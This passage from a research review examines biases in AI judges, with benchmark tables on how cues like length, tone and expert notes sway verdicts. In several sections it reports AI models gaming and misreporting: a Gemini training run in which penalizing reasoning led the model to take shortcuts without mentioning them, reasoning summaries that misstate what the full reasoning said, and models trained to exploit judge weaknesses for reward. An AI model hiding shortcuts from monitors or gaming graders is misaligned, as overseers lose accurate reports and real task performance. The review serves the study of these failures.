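b = (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀),

where *p*₀ is how often the favoured outcome occurs without the cue, *p*₁ is how often it occurs with the cue, and *b* is the estimated share of biased responses. Suppose a judge picks answer B in 50 of 100 comparisons, and in 80 after B gets an "expert" label. Then *b* is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. The figure is higher than the 30 extra wins because the formula assumes that a biased verdict always goes to B, including when B would have won anyway.

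Now suppose that among the 80 rationales for B, 5 acknowledge that the label mattered, 15 mention it without saying whether it mattered, and 60 leave it out. The researchers give the model the benefit of the doubt by assuming that all 20 rationales that mention the label belong to biased verdicts. That still leaves at least 40 biased verdicts whose rationales don't mention it. This estimate is more informative than a plain acknowledgement rate because it compares what the rationales disclose with how much the cue changed the verdicts.

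Auditors outside an AI company face a further difficulty, because companies often show only a summary of a model's reasoning. In the giraffe test, Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning almost never acknowledged the bet's influence, but the summaries looked more honest. Some summaries left out the model's claims to be accurate, and some added an acknowledgment of the bet's influence that wasn't in the full reasoning.

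Removing a cue is safer than relying on a judge to disclose it. When the researchers told the grading agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment, Claude Code stopped favouring particular labels but Codex didn't. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both agents. A developer can remove source labels this way, but not length or tone, which are part of the answer.

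### What happens when training penalizes the reasoning

Evidence from Google suggests that training a judge to stop writing things like "most people prefer this answer" could make it mention a cue less without making it any harder to sway. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) to a model's written reasoning.

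Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end.

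In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty is probably why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. However, the run was small and used a model that Google didn't release, and the model was solving tasks instead of judging answers.

Training could put the same pressure on a judge if a developer rewarded rationales for sounding impartial. The judge could earn that reward by leaving the label out of its rationale while still basing its verdict on the label. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

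## Will more capable judges be harder to sway?

More capable judges will probably be harder to sway with some cues, but recent tests give little reason to expect them to resist every cue. Judges released in 2026 hardly react to the order of the answers or to a claim about what most people prefer. But an emotional tone or an invented citation still changes many of their verdicts, in several cases more than it did for judges from 2024. Greater capability may also help less if the answers judges compare become closer in quality.

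### Stronger judges on JudgeBiasBench

Some of the best evidence that capable judges are steadier comes from JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues' test of 12 biases. The table covers its seven general-purpose models. The first column of figures shows how often each judge was right before the researchers added a cue. The other columns show the percentage of those correct verdicts that a cue turned into wrong ones.

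| Judge | Accuracy without a cue | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Majority claim | All 12 biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9 | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 19.5 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.4 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 11.8 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 | 8.8 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 80.4 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.8 | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 | 21.7 | 22.2 |
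| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.8 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 23.3 | 31.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1 | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 | 43.6 | 35.2 |

The four most accurate judges were also the hardest to sway. The difference between them and the other judges is even greater if we also count wrong verdicts that became correct. Cues turned 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones, but also turned 291 of its wrong verdicts into correct ones, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points, compared with more than 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

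Among the top four, overall steadiness is a poor guide to how well a judge resists any particular cue. o4-mini was the hardest to sway with a majority claim and the easiest to sway with length. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for the good results of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1 and o4-mini, but Kimi K2, which isn't a reasoning model, did about as well as o4-mini, so general capability could explain the pattern just as easily.

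The benchmark probably makes strong judges look steadier than they are. The researchers kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the better answer. Pairs that mislead one strong judge tend to mislead others, so this filter probably removed some that would have misled other strong judges. The researchers also put the padding, attractive formatting and confident tone in the worse answer. A judge that marks answers down for padding would do well on such a test, even though padding affects its verdicts.

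### Judges released in 2026

Lukassen and colleagues also tested whether judges disliked any cues by adding some of them to each answer in turn. In October 2026 they gave the same prompts to two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. The table shows how many verdicts in 100 each cue changed, minus the number that changed on identical reruns. "Worse" and "better" refer to the answer that contained the cue. The researchers added the emotional tone to the better answer in half the prompts and to the worse answer in the rest.

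| Judge | Answers swapped | Majority claim | Padding, worse | Padding, better | Citation, worse | Citation, better | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 37 | 15 | 16 | 7 | 13 | 7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 21 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 1 | 3 | 19 | 32 | 29 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 14 | 31 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 5 | 1 | 13 | 9 | 35 | 31 |
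| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 17 | 12 | 26 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 12 | 29 | 35 |

Position bias has almost disappeared, but the newer judges are not steadier overall than GPT-4o. The average score across the study's twelve tests was 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.7 for GPT-4o and 9.7 for the median 2026 judge.

As the padding columns show, a researcher who padded only the worse answers would wrongly conclude that the 2026 judges ignore length. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answers instead, each of those judges changed at least 10% of its verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, so its accuracy rose from 86% to 95% when the better answer was padded. The newer judges penalized padding, and GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy fell from 94% to 75%.

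Tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was emotional, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy dropped from 94% to 18% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 97% to 42%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker judge, fell only from 87% to 71%.

Some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable. An invented citation may deserve distrust, and an emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear. The two answers in the tone test differed mainly in clarity and coherence, so a more capable judge could be reacting to a real loss of quality. Human ratings of the same rewrites would help separate good judgment from bias, but the study has none.

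The 2026 judges tend to be swayed by emotional tone on the same prompts. When an emotional tone changed one judge's verdict on a prompt, it also changed another's 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first judge's verdict stayed the same. Adding more frontier judges to a panel would therefore do little to reduce the effect of emotional tone.

### Formatting

The 2026 comparison left out formatting, which had a strong effect on slightly older judges. *Judging the Judges* compared plain-prose answers with versions of the same content in Markdown, the markup used for headings, bold text and bullet points. The table shows each judge's net win rate for the Markdown version and for an answer expanded with filler, under a basic prompt with no protection against bias. The last column shows each judge's accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs.

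| Judge | Markdown version | Expanded version | Accuracy on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +76% | +40% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +72% | +24% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +68% | −12% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o | +10% | −4% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +40% | +44% | 66.5% |

The three most accurate judges had the strongest preference for Markdown. Five judges are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that the preference weakens as judges get better at spotting misleading answers.

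Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so a mild preference for it would be sensible. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges 73% to 97%. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between the people and most of the judges is large.

### Verdicts about harm and morality

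Few studies have tested recent frontier judges on harmful content. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) compared four judges on two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS, and a set of school essays. They changed the layout, wording or length of each text, resubmitted some texts unaltered, and rewrote some of the safety texts to reverse the correct verdict. The table shows the average percentage of verdicts that matched the expected one.

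| Judge | HarmBench | FORTRESS | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.9 | 78.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3 | 70.0 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.3 | 63.5 | 53.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.5 | 69.4 | 37.3 |

Llama 4 Maverick was the cheapest judge and did best on both safety benchmarks. This is weak evidence that the most expensive model isn't always the best judge, because the researchers started from only ten texts per benchmark.

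The scores also include ordinary mistakes. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict only 68% of the time when they saw the same text repeatedly with no changes. After changes to only blank lines, spaces or indentation, they gave it 50% to 62% of the time, so most of the shortfall from 100% can't come from layout.

On moral questions, a high level of reasoning may matter more than the choice of model. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured how far models leaned towards "yes" or "no" because of how a question was set up, with zero meaning no lean. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.32 with thinking off and 0.04 at its maximum setting. Smaller amounts of thinking did little to reduce the lean. Between no thinking and a low setting, the score went from 0.27 to 0.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.07 to 0.12 for Sonnet 5.

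With thinking off, Sonnet 5 showed this bias much less than the older Sonnet 4.6. Opus 5, from Anthropic's larger product tier, showed it more than either. A developer who switched from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5 without turning on thinking would have made the bias worse.

### Judges that can check the facts

Developers may give an AI judge tools to inspect the files an agent has edited or the database it has changed, which ought to make the judge less influenced by outside opinions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four judges: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3 235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

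More capable judges were not consistently harder to sway with a note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that it had failed, or succeeded. Each judge assessed the same piece of work three times without the note and three times with it, and the researchers took the majority verdict for each condition. The note always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict. It overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts in all five sets of tasks, and up to 40% in the worst case.

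In one example, an agent moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived and passed the work. After reading the false note, it confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the work. Another AI model classified 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful changes as cases like this one, where the judge reaches the right conclusion and then defers to the expert. The two open-weight judges' errors more often came from inventing evidence or stopping the investigation too early.

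The Claude judges changed more of their verdicts in cases they investigated for longer (correlations of 0.21 and 0.23), while the open-weight judges changed fewer. Difficult cases probably take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigation made the Claude judges easier to sway.

An expert's opinion is also a better reason than padding to change a verdict, since a judge can't tell that the note is false and deferring to a specialist is often wise. Brown and colleagues found that the claim in the note mattered most. A note that named a source without asserting anything had about the same effect as irrelevant text of the same length. But even a hedged remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts, which is much harder to defend when the judge has checked the work itself.

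### Why progress might help

On an optimistic view, more capable judges will detect real differences between answers more reliably, leaving fewer close calls for a cue to decide. They should then be steadier even if their bias for or against the cue stays just as strong. The results from JudgeBiasBench fit this view, as does the tendency of typed decision models to change mainly their least confident verdicts.

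But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer often overturned even confident verdicts, so confidence protects a judge only against weaker cues.

Position bias shows that developers can nearly eliminate a well-known weakness. It was among the first biases researchers documented, and a fix is easy to check because a judge's verdict should stay the same when the order of the answers is swapped. Nobody has such a simple test for how much tone or formatting should affect a judge's verdict.

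### Why learned cues might persist

One reason for pessimism is that models learn what a good answer looks like from human choices and other models' outputs, both of which contain stylistic patterns. A more capable model may learn those patterns better, along with everything else. Consistent with this, newer training seems to have replaced a preference for padding with a preference against it.

New releases don't bring steady improvement either. Yang and colleagues tested four successive MiniMax models and found no reliable gain in accuracy. Swapping the order of the answers changed 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts, depending on the model, and the newest model, M2.7, had the highest rate.

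A judge can also have useful information that its verdict doesn't reflect. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied 64 judges with downloadable weights. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict which answer was better. The probe scored 0.846, and 0.686 after the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.507. Some of the judges' wrong verdicts therefore came from how they used the information they had, and making a model more knowledgeable wouldn't necessarily correct that.

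But much of the probe's advantage came from surface features. It gained most on data where those features predicted the human labels, so it had partly learned people's preferences for style. When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probe did no better than the judges' verdicts.

A judge may also favor the kind of work it would have produced itself. *Judging the Judges* cites another team's analysis in which this self-preference was not strongly correlated with a judge's capability, so more capable judges may still have it. But judges that compared answers by Gemini and Claude models didn't consistently favor their own family. A model may also favor its own work because it misses the same flaws when judging that it missed when writing, rather than because of style. Whichever the cause, the risk is similar for a developer who wants one frontier model to grade another version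 of itself.

### When answers become harder to tell apart

Judges could also improve without becoming harder to sway in practice, because the models they judge are improving too. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a judge adds 0.5 to answer A's quality score for a cue, then prefers the answer with the higher score. The cue changes the verdict only when A is worse than the other answer by less than 0.5.

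If the leads are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the cue changes the verdict in 0.5/4 of the pairs, or 12.5%. If the answers are closer and the leads run only from −1 to 1, it changes 0.5/2, or 25%. The judge's bias toward the cue is the same in both cases, but the share of pairs with leads small enough for the cue to reverse is twice as large when the answers are closer.

The same rule can represent a sharper judge. Let *L* be the largest lead, *b* the bonus and *k* how strongly the judge registers a difference in quality. As long as *b* is no larger than *kL*, the share of changed verdicts is

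b/(2kL).

Doubling *k* cuts the share from 25% back to 12.5%. If *L* then halves because the competing models have become more alike, the share returns to 25%. The trend therefore depends on whether judges get better at telling answers apart faster than the answers converge, and on whether training raises or lowers *b*.

Real judges are more complicated than this, but the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested give the idea some support. These models changed their verdicts most often on pairs of answers written by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, two closely related models. The odds of a change were 60% lower on pairs that compared tested code with code from open models. The topics also differed between these groups, so similarity between the answers may not fully explain the gap.

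The damage depends on how a developer uses the verdicts. In a ranking of many models, close pairs carry little information, so a few changed verdicts may not affect the order much. But a safety filter acts on every verdict, and so does a training process that uses the judge's scores as rewards.

### Judges as training rewards

Training a model to score well with a judge tests the judge harder than any fixed list of cues, because the model can find weaknesses that no researcher thought to test. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* studied this with Qwen3 judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained the judges to match the scores of a larger reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained three other models to earn high scores from the Qwen3 judges and had the reference judge score the results.

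With non-reasoning judges, the models earned more and more reward, in most cases up to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Those scores generally peaked higher and fell later with a larger judge, but they still fell even with the 14B judge.

The researchers also used reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Models trained against these judges scored highly with the reference judge too, but by exploiting weaknesses that the judges shared. The high scores therefore don't show that the models had improved, and the reference judge's scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

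An ordinary accuracy check would not have predicted these outcomes. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge, the 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. Giving the 14B judge rubrics written by the reference judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but the reference scores of models trained against it were still falling at the end of training.

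Reasoning alone wasn't enough either. When reasoning judges hadn't trained on the reference judge's written reasoning, models trained against them showed the same fall as models trained against non-reasoning judges. The amount of reasoning also mattered, with results improving as the judges' average reasoning length rose from 43 to 200 to 982 tokens. Judges that learned to reason like the reference judge may also have learned its weaknesses, which would help explain why they had some in common.

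These experiments trained fairly small models against fairly small judges and used another AI judge as the standard. A frontier judge might take longer to exploit, but a frontier model trained against it would also be better at finding its weaknesses.

### How far the results can be extended

Few size comparisons are available for predicting how future judges will behave, and most cover Qwen and Llama models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Robustness to THEATER's phrases and false arguments rose steadily with size in Qwen 2.5, and larger safety judges were often somewhat steadier, with clear exceptions. But the gains on negated questions had nearly levelled off by 32 billion parameters, so extrapolating from the smallest models would overestimate the benefit of further increases in size.

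Comparisons between model generations include the newest judges, but several things change at once. GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Sol differ in training data, methods and probably size, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to separate their effects. The trends also depend on the cue. From GPT-3.5 Turbo to the 2026 judges, judges became much less susceptible to answer order but more susceptible to emotional tone, so a forecast based on either trend would be wrong about the other.

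Evidence is scarcest for the most capable judges and the most serious verdicts, those about harm. Lukassen and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet and Haiku models but not its larger Opus tier, and their questions covered maths, science and general requests rather than harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's large comparison of safety judges used models from 2024 or earlier. No study has yet compared how several sizes of a late-2026 model, with thinking on and off, judge harmful answers with an apology added at the start.
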